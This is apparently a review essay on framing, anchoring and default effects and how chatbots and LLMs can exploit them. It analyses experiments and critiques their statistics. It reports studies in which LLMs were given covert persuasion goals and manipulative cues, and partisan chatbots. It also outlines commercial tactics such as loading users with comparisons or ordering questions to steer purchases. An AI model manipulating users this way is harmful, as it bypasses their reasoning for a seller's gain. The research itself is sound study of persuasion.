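# Framing, Anchoring and Defaults as Persuasion Strategies in Conversational AI

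## How wording, numbers and defaults influence choices, and what changes in a conversation

Framing, anchoring and defaults are three ways in which the presentation of a choice affects what people choose. A framing effect occurs when people choose or judge differently because the same thing is described in different words. Anchoring occurs when a number that a person has already considered shifts a later numerical judgement towards it. A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Psychologists and economists developed all three ideas using questionnaires, enrolment forms and shop displays. Conversational agents are software that interacts with people in natural language, from scripted chatbots to large language models (LLMs). They now present many of the same choices, and researchers have begun to measure whether the same effects occur in conversation.

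### Heuristics and choice architecture

The psychology goes back to a research programme called heuristics and biases. A heuristic is a mental rule that gives a quick answer to a hard question. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, compared heuristics to the way people judge distance by eye, where an object seems closer the more sharply they see it. This rule usually works because distant objects look hazier, but people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on a clear day. Because the errors have a predictable direction, anyone who controls the conditions can produce them on purpose. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes three heuristics: judging by resemblance, judging by how easily examples come to mind, and adjusting from an anchor. Later work added framing and status quo bias. Tversky and Kahneman explained framing with prospect theory,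 their account of how people value gains and losses. Status quo bias is the tendency to keep an option because it is labelled as the current one.

Economists turned these findings into a way of designing choices. Choice architecture is the way options are presented, ordered and pre-selected when someone chooses, and Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, call whoever arranges it a choice architect. A nudge is a change in choice architecture meant to shift behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. The textbook chapter *Nudges and Choice Architecture* puts the definition into a formula for the appeal of an option *j*:

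U_j = V(x_j, p_j) + γ·d_j(a) + ε_j

V is the value the chooser sees in the option's features x and price p, and ε is random variation. d_j(a) describes how the choice architecture *a* presents the option, such as whether it is the default or where it appears in a list, and γ is how much that presentation affects the choice. For a perfectly rational chooser, γ is zero.

A user asks a phone company's chat assistant to help them choose between two plans. Basic costs $15 a month for 10 gigabytes of data, and Unlimited costs $40 a month with no data cap. If the company cuts the price of Unlimited to $30, it changes V. If it withdraws Basic, it removes an option. If the assistant announces that Unlimited will start on Monday unless the user objects, this is a nudge, because prices and features stay the same and only d changes.

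*Rethinking nudge* (Mongin and Cozic, 2018) separates three meanings of "nudge": an intervention that interferes very little, one that uses people's failures of rationality, and one that protects people from the effects of those failures. None of these implies the others. The announcement about Monday interferes little and relies on inertia, but it doesn't protect people who need only 4 gigabytes. Mongin and Cozic also doubt that everything on the usual list is a failure of rationality. They don't think it is irrational to care about what one already has, and they think adjusting from an anchor can be a sensible procedure. They find framing the hardest to defend as rational.

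### Reasons, nudges and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion broadly, as any influence directed at changing what someone believes or does, and distinguishes two kinds. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason. If the assistant points out that the user went over 10 gigabytes in each of the last five months, it gives a reason. If it invents a deadline, it deceives the user, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation.

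Much commercial steering lies between these examples. Sunstein's *Manipulation* lists everyday cases in which every sentence of the pitch can be true, such as a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night but leaves out $90 of compulsory fees, or a landlord who keeps tenants focused on the monthly rent rather than the very high running costs.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each family misses clear cases. People call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are visible, so the popular criterion of hidden influence is too narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a version of that criterion, influence without the person's full awareness or understanding.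 For experiments with chatbots, the most workable definition is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, because it focuses on how a message works, which an experiment can vary, rather than on what its sender intended.

Whether nudges are manipulative is also an open question. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to phrase the risk one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a packed subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The shove isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, the phone assistant has to name one plan first, but this does not by itself justify the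 company ordering the plans by profit margin.

### From a form to a dialogue

On a web form, the user can see the two plans side by side. A designer can still steer the choice by ticking one plan in advance or giving it a brighter colour, which *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) calls digital nudging, but the ticked box is visible on the screen.

In a chat, the user knows only about the plans and features mentioned so far. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, call this a conversational choice environment. It consists of the decision scenario, in which the agent presents the alternatives, and the decision context, which is all the conversation leading up to it. The context offers opportunities for influence that a single page lacks. For example, after the agent asks four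 questions about how often the user streams films on the train, the Unlimited plan sounds sensible even before the agent has named either plan.

An assistant may also present options one at a time. *Hear2Act* (2026), a benchmark for spoken assistants, instructs the models it tests to take one action per turn: recommend exactly one option, ask one question, or confirm. They may confirm only when the user has clearly accepted and seems to have no remaining concerns. An assistant built like this could offer Unlimited alone and mention Basic only if the user hesitated. If the user said "Hm, forty dollars," it might also ask about their budget or remind them how annoying it is to run out of data. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) contrasts chatbots with posters and text-message campaigns, which cannot answer one person's worry or build rapport over several turns.

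Replacing a menu with a chat can narrow what people consider even when nobody is trying to sell them anything, which gives an advantage to a company that does want to sell a particular product. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 362 residents of New York and New Jersey chose a live event from a catalogue of roughly 4,000, with a chance of winning real tickets. Some used drop-down filters, some used an LLM chat, and some had both. Chat users searched an average of 1.10 of the three event categories, compared with 1.87 for filter users. They also made about twice as many searches for things the catalogue did not contain, such as food events, which the menu would have shown were unavailable. Of the chat users, 62.8% picked something from the first ten results, compared with 49.0% of filter users. However, the chat ranked events by closeness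 to the query while the filter page listed them by date, so chat users had better reason to stop early. Still, among people who arrived with no particular event in mind, chat users valued their choice about $16 less than filter users did.

### Measuring an effect

Suppose the phone company assigns users at random to two versions of the assistant. When the assistant describes Unlimited as the user's current plan, 60% choose it. When it describes both plans neutrally, 40% do. The plainest measure is the difference, 20 percentage points. The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing Unlimited in the two groups: 60 to 40 is 1.5, 40 to 60 is 0.67, and 1.5 divided by 0.67 is 2.25. Cohen's h, the standardised measure for proportions, is

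h = 2·arcsin(√p1) − 2·arcsin(√p2)

with the angles in radians. Here it comes to 1.772 − 1.369, or about 0.40. The reason for the arcsine is that the sampling error of a raw percentage depends on the percentage itself, whereas after this transformation it is roughly the same anywhere on the scale. Equal values of h are therefore about equally easy to detect, and equal differences in points are not, as the two ten-point rows below show.

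| Comparison | Percentage points | Odds ratio | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% against 40% | 20 | 2.25 | 0.40 |
| 60% against 50% | 10 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| 15% against 5% | 10 | 3.35 | 0.34 |
| 39% against 10% (Pilli and Nallur) | 29 | 6.08 | 0.72 |

The bottom row comes from a real chatbot. Pilli and Nallur asked people to divide a road-safety budget between cars and highways. When the chatbot described a 60/40 split as the current one, 16 of 41 participants chose it. When it described an even split as current, only 4 of 42 chose 60/40. The confidence interval they report for h, −0.13 to 1.58, includes zero, which seems inconsistent with their significance test (p = 0.002). The usual large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.29 to 1.15.

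The corresponding measure for averages is d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. If users who first hear a high price offer $34 a month for a plan and the others offer $30, with a standard deviation of $10, d is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large for both d and h. These labels don't measure importance, since an h of 0.1 on a phone company's sales page can be worth a lot of money.

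### Publication bias and preregistration

Published effect sizes are often too large because journals and authors prefer positive results, and null results go unpublished. Small samples make this publication bias worse. With 42 people in each group, the number Pilli and Nallur planned for, a difference is statistically significant only when h exceeds about 0.43. If the true effect is 0.20, any study of that size that finds a significant effect in the right direction will overstate it at least twofold. Tversky and Kahneman reported that even experienced research psychologists trusted small samples far too much and grossly overestimated how well the results would replicate. *Nudges and Choice Architecture* reports that reassessments of the pooled evidence on nudges in general suggest smaller average effects than the famous cases do.

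Preregistration is one remedy. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated public record of their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis, so that they cannot change these unnoticed after seeing the results. Allu and Kagan registered the prediction that people would value their chosen event more after a chat than after using filters, and then had to report that participants did not. Pilli and Nallur also registered their hypotheses, and their paper shows a clear status quo effect in only one of three scenarios. However, preregistration does not compensate for a sample that is too small.

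### Three claims and their control groups

Reports on persuasive chatbots tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

To show that the effect survives in a chat, researchers need a control group that has the same conversation with neutral wording. In the budget experiment, 29% chose the 60/40 split when the chatbot called neither option current. Calling 60/40 current raised that by about 10 points (h of about 0.22). The rest of the 29-point gap between the two non-neutral versions arose because calling the even split current drew people away from 60/40. The control conversation may also influence choices, since *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites earlier evidence that an LLM instructed to stay neutral can still move preferences in a short exchange. To show that chat makes an effect stronger or weaker, researchers must also randomly assign people to a chat or a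 form. In a choice between two college jobs, Pilli and Nallur found an h of 0.20, compared with 1.26 in the original questionnaire study. But most of their participants were British and the colleges were American, which they offer as a possible explanation, so the drop doesn't show that chat weakens the effect.

Another claim is that a machine produces the effect as well as a person does. Testing it requires human persuaders with the same task, information and medium, as in the typed conversations of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). It also requires a control group that nobody tries to persuade, since the machine and the human could perform equally because neither has any effect. Comparing conversations with single messages does not test this claim. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two LLMs moved British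 adults' political opinions 2.9 and 3.6 percentage points further than a 200-word message by the same model. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference between single messages and interactive exchanges. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the meta-analysis measured LLMs against human communicators, so its null result concerns whether the LLMs' advantage over people depends on format. That result also rests on only four interactive comparisons.

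The hardest claim to establish is that the framing, anchor or default persuades the user, rather than the ordinary argument that comes with it. In the formula above, an argument changes V because the user learns something about the plans, while the technique works through γ·d. An LLM instructed to sell Unlimited will use both in one sentence, so the control group needs the same facts and arguments without the technique.

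Some recent studies hold content roughly constant to isolate what conversation adds, rather than what a frame or an anchor adds. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) used the same key arguments in an essay and in a chatbot that could use at most one per turn. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the comparison group read a single fixed response with overlapping content, under the same assistant header but with no box to type in. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards as one-sided as the chatbot's advocacy, so a gap between cards and chat could come from the exchange, from better arguments or from manipulative tactics. Comparing their two chat conditions comes closer to isolating the tactics, because the model had a covert goal in both but was instructed to use specific manipulative cues in only one. However, the model wrote freely in both, so the arguments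 may have differed along with the cues.

A stricter test would give two groups of users the same script except for one clause. Both groups would read identical facts about Basic and Unlimited, but only one would read that Unlimited is the plan they already have. This design suits equivalence framing, which describes the same facts in two ways, but not emphasis framing, which stresses some true considerations over others, because changing the emphasis also changes the content.

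## How the wording of options changes choices, and framing by chatbots

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the standard demonstration of a framing effect in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second programme. Both groups faced the same choice, because saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die.

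### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman argue that wording changes choices because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than as final totals, and the wording sets that point. "200 people will be saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count the lives saved, while "400 people will die" encourages them to start from everyone being alive and count the deaths.

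Their value function turns a gain or loss of size x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the two constants in 1992 from choices between gambles for money. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional life counts slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, so a loss weighs more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The full theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight. According to *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), these weights exaggerate low probabilities and understate moderate and high ones. The following calculation for the disease problem leaves them out.

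| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 |
| Lives lost | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 = −417.7 |

The certain option has the higher value when outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble has the higher value when they are described as lives lost. This reversal comes entirely from the exponent. If it were exactly 1, the two options would tie in both versions. Loss aversion plays no part, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both values in the bottom row and doesn't change their order. Restoring the 1992 decision weights hardly changes the top row, but in the bottom row it raises the gamble's value to about −353, which widens its lead over the certain option.

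### Complete and incomplete descriptions

The two versions of the disease problem also differ in what they leave out about the certain option. "200 people will be saved" omits the 400 deaths, while "400 people will die" omits the survivors. Both versions give the good and bad outcomes of the gamble. Perhaps people prefer an option when they have read only good news about it. Some may also take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200.

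In prospect theory, leaving out the 400 people who are not saved shouldn't matter. When the text counts lives saved, those people are a gain of zero, and v(0) = 0, so mentioning them adds nothing to the value of the option. DeKay and Dou tested this in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024). They wrote nine versions of the options in terms of gains and nine in terms of losses, which makes 81 possible pairs, and ran the test with 906 people online and 521 students. The usual framing effect could grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the descriptions mentioned good outcomes, bad outcomes or both.

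This result favours categorical theories. One of these, fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people reduce the options to a gist, such as "some people live" against "maybe nobody lives", and ignore the exact numbers. But DeKay and Dou still found a considerable framing effect after balancing the descriptions. It appeared even among people who read complete descriptions of both options, where categorical theories predict no effect. The finding rested on only 97 people.

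In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) therefore repeated the experiment with a sample of 1,697 people that closely matched US census data, and gave 477 of them complete descriptions. All the earlier effects appeared again, including the unexpected one. This is good evidence that equivalence framing affects choices even when the descriptions are complete.

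The explanation for the effect is less certain. Of the theories DeKay compared, only a rescaled version of the "explicated valence account" fitted the data from all the samples. This account scores options by the good and bad outcomes their descriptions state. In an earlier poster that already included the census-matched sample, DeKay (2024) reported that no model completely explained the effect. The rescaled version therefore seems to have been developed after the data were collected, and it needs to be tested on new data.

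A chatbot can reduce framing effects by describing each option completely, but this doesn't remove them. Short chat messages often leave things out, and giving only the attractive half of each option can enlarge a framing effect. Even when a chatbot gives both halves, it can influence the choice by counting from one reference point rather than another.

### Risky-choice, attribute and goal framing

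The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, with the outcomes worded as gains or as losses. Attribute framing describes one property of one thing in a favourable or unfavourable way, as when a surgeon quotes a survival rate instead of a fatality rate. In goal framing, a speaker encourages someone to act by describing either the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting.

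The phone company's assistant could use all of these. Suppose the user now pays a rival company $65 a month. Unlimited still costs $40 and Basic $15, but the company adds a $50 fee to Basic in any month when the user goes over the data cap, which happens every other month. Both plans therefore cost an average of $40 a month.

| Type | One possible message | An alternative message | Same facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
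| Risky choice | "Compared with your bill now, Unlimited saves you $25 every month. Basic gives you an even chance of saving $50 or nothing." | "Compared with a $15 bill, Unlimited costs you $25 more every month. Basic gives you an even chance of paying $50 more or nothing more." | Yes |
| Attribute | "Basic lasts the whole month for 80% of our customers." | "Basic runs out early for 20% of our customers." | Yes |
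| Goal | "If you switch today, you'll get a $60 credit." | "If you don't switch today, you'll miss out on a $60 credit." | Yes |
| Emphasis | "With Unlimited you never have to check how much data you've used." | "With Basic you pay only $15 in a light month." | No |

Under the value function, a user who counts savings from $65 values Unlimited at 17.0 and Basic at 15.6, and so prefers Unlimited. A user who counts extra costs from $15 values Unlimited at −38.2 and Basic at −35.2, and so prefers Basic. A company that wants to sell Unlimited should therefore present the risky choice as savings from the old bill.

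One attribute message makes Basic sound adequate, while the other makes it sound risky. Both goal messages encourage the user to switch, and differ only in how strongly they do so. A goal-framing experiment therefore compares how well the two messages persuade. To find out whether either one works, researchers have to add a group that receives neither.

The bottom row shows emphasis framing, where the two messages give the user different information. It is probably more common in commercial chats than equivalence framing, since an assistant has to pick a few features out of dozens and can also describe rival products more cautiously. It is also much harder to distinguish from ordinary argument.

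### The order in which people think of reasons

Prospect theory is an "as-if" account, meaning that it predicts which option people choose without describing their thoughts as they choose. Query theory is an attempt to describe those thoughts. According to query theory, people construct a preference by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as "why should I take this?" and "why shouldn't I?", and answering them from memory. The first question gets the fuller answer because recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the opposing set. On this account, a frame works largely by determining which question people ask first.

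Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, pooled findings from 27 papers on risky choices, choices between earlier and later rewards, and choices between options with several features. The frame changed the order in which people considered reasons (d = 0.34, 11,202 participants), and the order and content of their thoughts accounted for part of the frame's effect on their choices. In some experiments, researchers controlled the order themselves, typically by having participants list the reasons for one option before the reasons for the other. The effect of the frame on choice was d = 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.09) without this intervention and d = 0.39 (0.25 to 0.53) with it.

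More than half of the effect disappeared when the order changed, but the rest was clearly above zero, so order explains only part of it. An effect of 0.92 is very large for framing. Johnson and Weber, two of the four authors, helped to develop query theory, and researchers who want to study the mechanism of an effect naturally pick tasks that produce a big one. The proportion by which the effect fell is probably a better guide than the 0.92.

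The finding matters for conversational agents because they control the order of questions. A web page can put one plan above the other, but it can't make the user stop and think about the first plan before reading on. An assistant can ask "When did you last run out of data?", wait for an answer, and only then ask "What else would you do with $25 a month?" By then the user has already recalled and described being stuck at a railway station without a map. Neither question is slanted, but if query theory is right, asking them in the opposite order would make more people choose Basic.

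The same technique could protect users. An assistant that recognised a strong frame, for example in an advertisement the user had pasted in, could ask first for the reasons that the advertisement leads the user to consider second. Both uses are inferences from experiments in which researchers told people what to list and when. A direct test would give two groups of users the same assistant and questions, and randomise only the order of the questions.

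### Framing effects after an easy or a demanding chat

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested all three types of framing in a chat. They recruited 595 people in the United Kingdom and analysed data from 548 of them. Each person talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, first about an unrelated subject and then about one choice problem, worded in one of two ways.

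The unrelated part had two versions. In the simple dialogue, the chatbot asked a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the demanding one, it described four artists in terms of each other. The first performed three shows for 2,000 units each and had four stars, the second performed twice as many shows, the third performed as many as the second for half the pay of the first, and so on. People had to say which artist they preferred and why, and remember the details of the fourth for later, so they were still holding these in mind when they reached the choice problem. Those who had the demanding dialogue rated it as much more mentally taxing than the others rated the simple one (d = 0.85).

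The risky-choice problem was a smaller version of the disease problem, with 100 people trapped in a tunnel after a traffic accident. One plan would save 25 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. The attribute problem was a choice between a restaurant rated 6 out of 10 and a more distant one rated 7. The chatbot gave the distances either in miles (5 and 9) or in minutes by bus (12 and 22), and told everyone the average speed of the bus, so both versions contained the same facts. The goal problem was a choice between a car and public transport for a ten-mile trip, with or without a note on carbon emissions.

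| Problem | Earlier study without the chatbot | After the simple dialogue | After the demanding dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | h = 0.19 | h = 0.21 (p = 0.39) | h = 0.73 (p = 0.001) |
| Attribute | h = 0.27 | h = 0.29 (p = 0.16) | h = 0.14 (p = 0.55) |
| Goal | h = 0.68 | h = 0.23 (p = 0.39) | h = 0.57 (p = 0.01) |

None of the effects after the simple dialogue is statistically significant, but groups of about 45 people are too small to detect effects of this size reliably, so the results don't show that framing failed. The risky-choice and attribute effects were almost exactly as large as in the earlier studies, as one would expect if a short, easy chat made no difference.

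Pilli and Nallur conclude that the demanding dialogue made people more susceptible to risky-choice and goal framing. This is plausible because people have to restate the problem for themselves ("25 saved means 75 dead") to resist a frame, and someone busy remembering an artist's pay may not be able to spare the mental effort. Earlier experiments outside chat also found stronger framing effects under mental load.

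The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests because the printed confidence intervals are too narrow. For risky choice after the simple dialogue, the interval of −0.001 to 0.410 implies a p-value of about 0.05, but the same row reports 0.39. The usual formula gives intervals about twice as wide. With these, the increase in the risky-choice effect from 0.21 to 0.73 has an interval of about −0.06 to 1.11, and the increase in the goal-framing effect has an interval of about −0.25 to 0.93, so both include zero. Averaged over all three problems, including attribute framing, where the effect decreased, the increase is 0.24, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.57. The load result is therefore a promising lead for a larger study. In the same project, load made no difference to the status quo effect.

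The goal problem is also flawed because one group read a note about emissions and the other read nothing, so the "frame" consisted of extra information. The note, as printed in the paper, was also wrong. It gave the saving from switching a 20-mile commute from car to public transport as around 9 kilograms of CO2 per day, or more than 21,700 kilograms per year. But 9 kilograms a day comes to less than 3,300 a year, even for someone who commutes every day. After the demanding dialogue, 38 of the 44 people who didn't see the note chose the car. Some of those who saw it and chose public transport may have been responding sensibly to such a large figure.

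The results support the claim that risky-choice framing still affects choices in a chat, at least after a demanding conversation. But no group in the experiment filled in a form or talked to a human, so the results can't show whether chat strengthens or weakens the effect, or whether a person would have produced a larger one.

If the load effect is real, it has a commercial use. Phone companies already describe plans in terms of each other ("the same data as Plus, at half the price of Max"), and an assistant could put a user through several such comparisons before presenting the choice that matters. A company might also want to know which users are most susceptible. Pilli and Nallur asked LLMs to predict each person's choice from demographic details and the chat transcript. In one goal-framing group, the transcript helped GPT-4.1 predict the majority's choice but not distinguish one person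 from another. The model predicted public transport for all 44 people when given only the choice problem, and the car for all 44 once it had the transcript, which raised its accuracy from 14% to 86%. For risky-choice and attribute framing, the transcript didn't help much.

### Chatbots that emphasise one side

*Exploring Conversational Agents as an Effective Tool for Measuring Cognitive Biases* (Pilli, 2024), an earlier experiment by the same group, is closer to what a sales assistant does. Its chatbot planned a trip over ten turns and repeatedly offered two options, one with higher carbon emissions. For 100 people, the chatbot praised the more polluting option and gave a dull fact about the other, saying for instance that Brussels had spectacular natural views while Malaga covered 66 square kilometres. Another 100 people got dull facts about both. The praise led more people to choose the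 more polluting option, but the effect size was only 0.109. Praising a city's scenery also gives people a reason to visit, so this was emphasis framing, and some of the small effect may have come from the content of the praise.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried the same with politics in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked 336 American adults to rate their preferred level of defence spending on an eight-point scale, before and after at least six exchanges with one of three chatbots. One chatbot argued for lower spending, one for higher, and one stayed neutral. They describe the experiment as a test of whether "framing alone suffices" to change people's minds, without misinformation or open partisanship.

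Ratings fell by an average of 0.44 points after conversations with the chatbot that favoured cuts and by 0.25 after conversations with the neutral one, but rose by 0.18 after conversations with the one that favoured more spending. The pro-spending chatbot's effect differed significantly from the neutral one's (d of about 0.39). The pro-cuts chatbot's did not (p = 0.41), although the abstract suggests that both chatbots outperformed the neutral one. More than half of the 0.44-point drop also occurred in the neutral group, which nobody had tried to persuade, so without that group the pro-cuts chatbot would have appeared to be persuasive.

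The experiment doesn't isolate framing. Wise and colleagues instructed both partisan chatbots to "persuasively convince the user" and to appeal to the same value, fiscal conservatism, but to argue for different conclusions. The chatbots then wrote their own arguments. The pro-cuts chatbot talked about moving money to schools and healthcare, and the other talked about jobs and technology. To measure how much the value frame contributed, the researchers would have needed another chatbot that argued just as hard for the same conclusion without appealing to that value.

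They also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from a chatbot's position when its message conflicts with their politics. Data from the control group provide little support for this effect.

| Group | Change in preference | Partisan chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, pro-spending chatbot | Towards the chatbot | 37% | 13% |
| Liberals, pro-spending chatbot | Away from the chatbot | 11% | 13% |
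| Conservatives, pro-cuts chatbot | Towards the chatbot | 23% | 17% |
| Conservatives, pro-cuts chatbot | Away from the chatbot | 34% | 26% |

Liberals were nearly three times as likely to raise their preference after an argument for more spending as after a neutral chat, and no more likely to lower it. Among conservatives who talked to the pro-cuts chatbot, 12 of 35 moved the other way, compared with 9 of 35 after the neutral chat, a difference that could easily be chance. Wise and colleagues give higher rates of backfire in the text, but these come from their reading of what participants wrote and include people who kept their rating and defended it more firmly.

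The results also call for caution because 178 of the 514 people recruited dropped out or didn't complete enough of the study, and those who found a chatbot's pitch annoying may have been more likely to leave. The paper is inconsistent in places, too. For example, the number of liberals who lowered their preference after talking to the pro-cuts chatbot is 39 of 46 in the discussion of themes, but 16 of 46 (35%) in the table of results.

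In a related experiment, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had people talk to politically biased models. According to Wise and colleagues, participants shifted their opinions and their division of a budget towards the model's side, even when it went against their own party. The models' bias showed mainly in which considerations they stressed, such as security or fairness. Models thus seem to stress some considerations over others when someone makes them partisan, but neither experiment can show how much of the persuasion came from this emphasis and how much from the arguments.

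### Summaries that change the tone of a review

A chatbot can also reframe a text without being told to persuade. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a UC San Diego press release, reports that customers are "32% more likely to buy a product" after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, and that LLM summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5% of cases. The underlying paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), gives the sentiment figure as 26.42%.

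To get this figure, they had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini then labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a summary counted as reframed if its label differed from that of the original. The average rate across the six models was about 22% for the reviews and 30% for the interviews, so the headline figure is higher than the rate for shopping. Labelling errors must also account for part of the figure. When Alessa and colleagues checked the labels against the star ratings of 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini was right 92% of the time, and a wrong label on either text can make an accurate summary look reframed. The models are old or small, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8B, and the rates may be quite different for the assistants people use in late 2026.

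More surprisingly, four of the models toned down praise in product reviews more often than they added it, according to an earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025). The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries for three models and 21% for the fourth. Only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

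The buying experiment used only the rarer cases, in which summaries had wrongly made neutral or negative reviews positive. Seventy people read either the original reviews or the summaries and said whether they would buy the product. They said yes in about 84% of cases after reading the summaries and 52% after reading the originals, which makes them about 60% more likely to buy in relative terms. The "32%" in the press release is the difference in percentage points (Cohen's h of about 0.7). People were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries.

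These numbers show what can happen when a summary gets the tone of a review badly wrong. The 32-point increase in buying can't be generalized to all summaries, because most keep the tone and most of the rest make the product sound less attractive. The significance test also assumes that all decisions are independent, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. The reported chi-squared value of 78 implies roughly 660 decisions, or nine to ten per person, if the two conditions were of similar size.

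It is also doubtful whether this is framing in the sense of the disease problem, because a summary that turns "the left earphone died after a week" into praise for the sound quality has removed a fact. A reader who doesn't know about the earphone has good reason to be keener on the product. The models also tended to draw more on the beginning of a text than on the middle, so a complaint that came after some opening praise was more likely to be left out. Readers can't notice the omission without going back to the review, and many people rely on such summaries. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of US adults said they refer to AI-generated summaries when they search online.

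One of the paper's reviewers asked whether human summarisers would have done any better. Alessa and colleagues replied that their goal was to measure the models, and that companies use LLMs at a scale where human summaries aren't feasible. This is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to publish automatic summaries, but it doesn't show how the models compare with people. People also leave things out when they summarise a long review, and a shop assistant paid on commission would probably not start with a fault such as the broken earphone.

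## How a first number pulls later judgements, and anchoring by chatbots

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the number had no bearing on the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

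### The anchoring index

Many anchoring experiments still use these two steps, a comparison followed by an estimate. Suppose a phone company asks customers how many megabytes of data they use in a week. One group first answers whether it is more or less than 1,000, and another group whether it is more or less than 2,000. Their median estimates are 1,350 and 1,750. The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995, divides the difference between the median estimates by the difference between the anchors:

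(1,750 − 1,350) / (2,000 − 1,000) = 400 / 1,000 = 0.40

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates rose by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune, the index is 20/55, or 0.36.

Comparing two anchors doesn't show which had the larger effect. Suppose a third group of customers hears no number and gives a median estimate of 1,500 megabytes. The low anchor then moved estimates by 150 out of a possible 500 megabytes (0.30), and the high anchor by 250 out of 500 (0.50).

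The index also differs from a standardised effect size such as d. If the two groups' average estimates differ by 400 megabytes and the standard deviation is 500, d is 0.8. If customers' estimates vary more and the standard deviation is 1,000, d is only 0.4, although the index is 0.40 in both cases. Researchers usually pool studies using d or a similar measure, so the pooled results don't directly show how many dollars a higher anchor is worth to a seller.

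When the judgement is about price, the comparison is usually an offer. In the standard design, described in *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021), the experimenter asks whether a person would buy an object for a certain price, then asks for the most they would pay. In a few studies, the experimenter also draws a price at random, and anyone whose stated maximum is higher actually buys the object at that price. People do best by answering honestly, because a maximum that is too high could commit them to a bad purchase and one that is too low could make them miss a bargain.

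### Rival explanations

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A customer who has just considered 2,000 megabytes starts from there, decides it is too high, and works downwards until reaching a number that seems plausible. Because the customer stops at the first plausible number rather than the most likely one, the estimate stays too close to the anchor.

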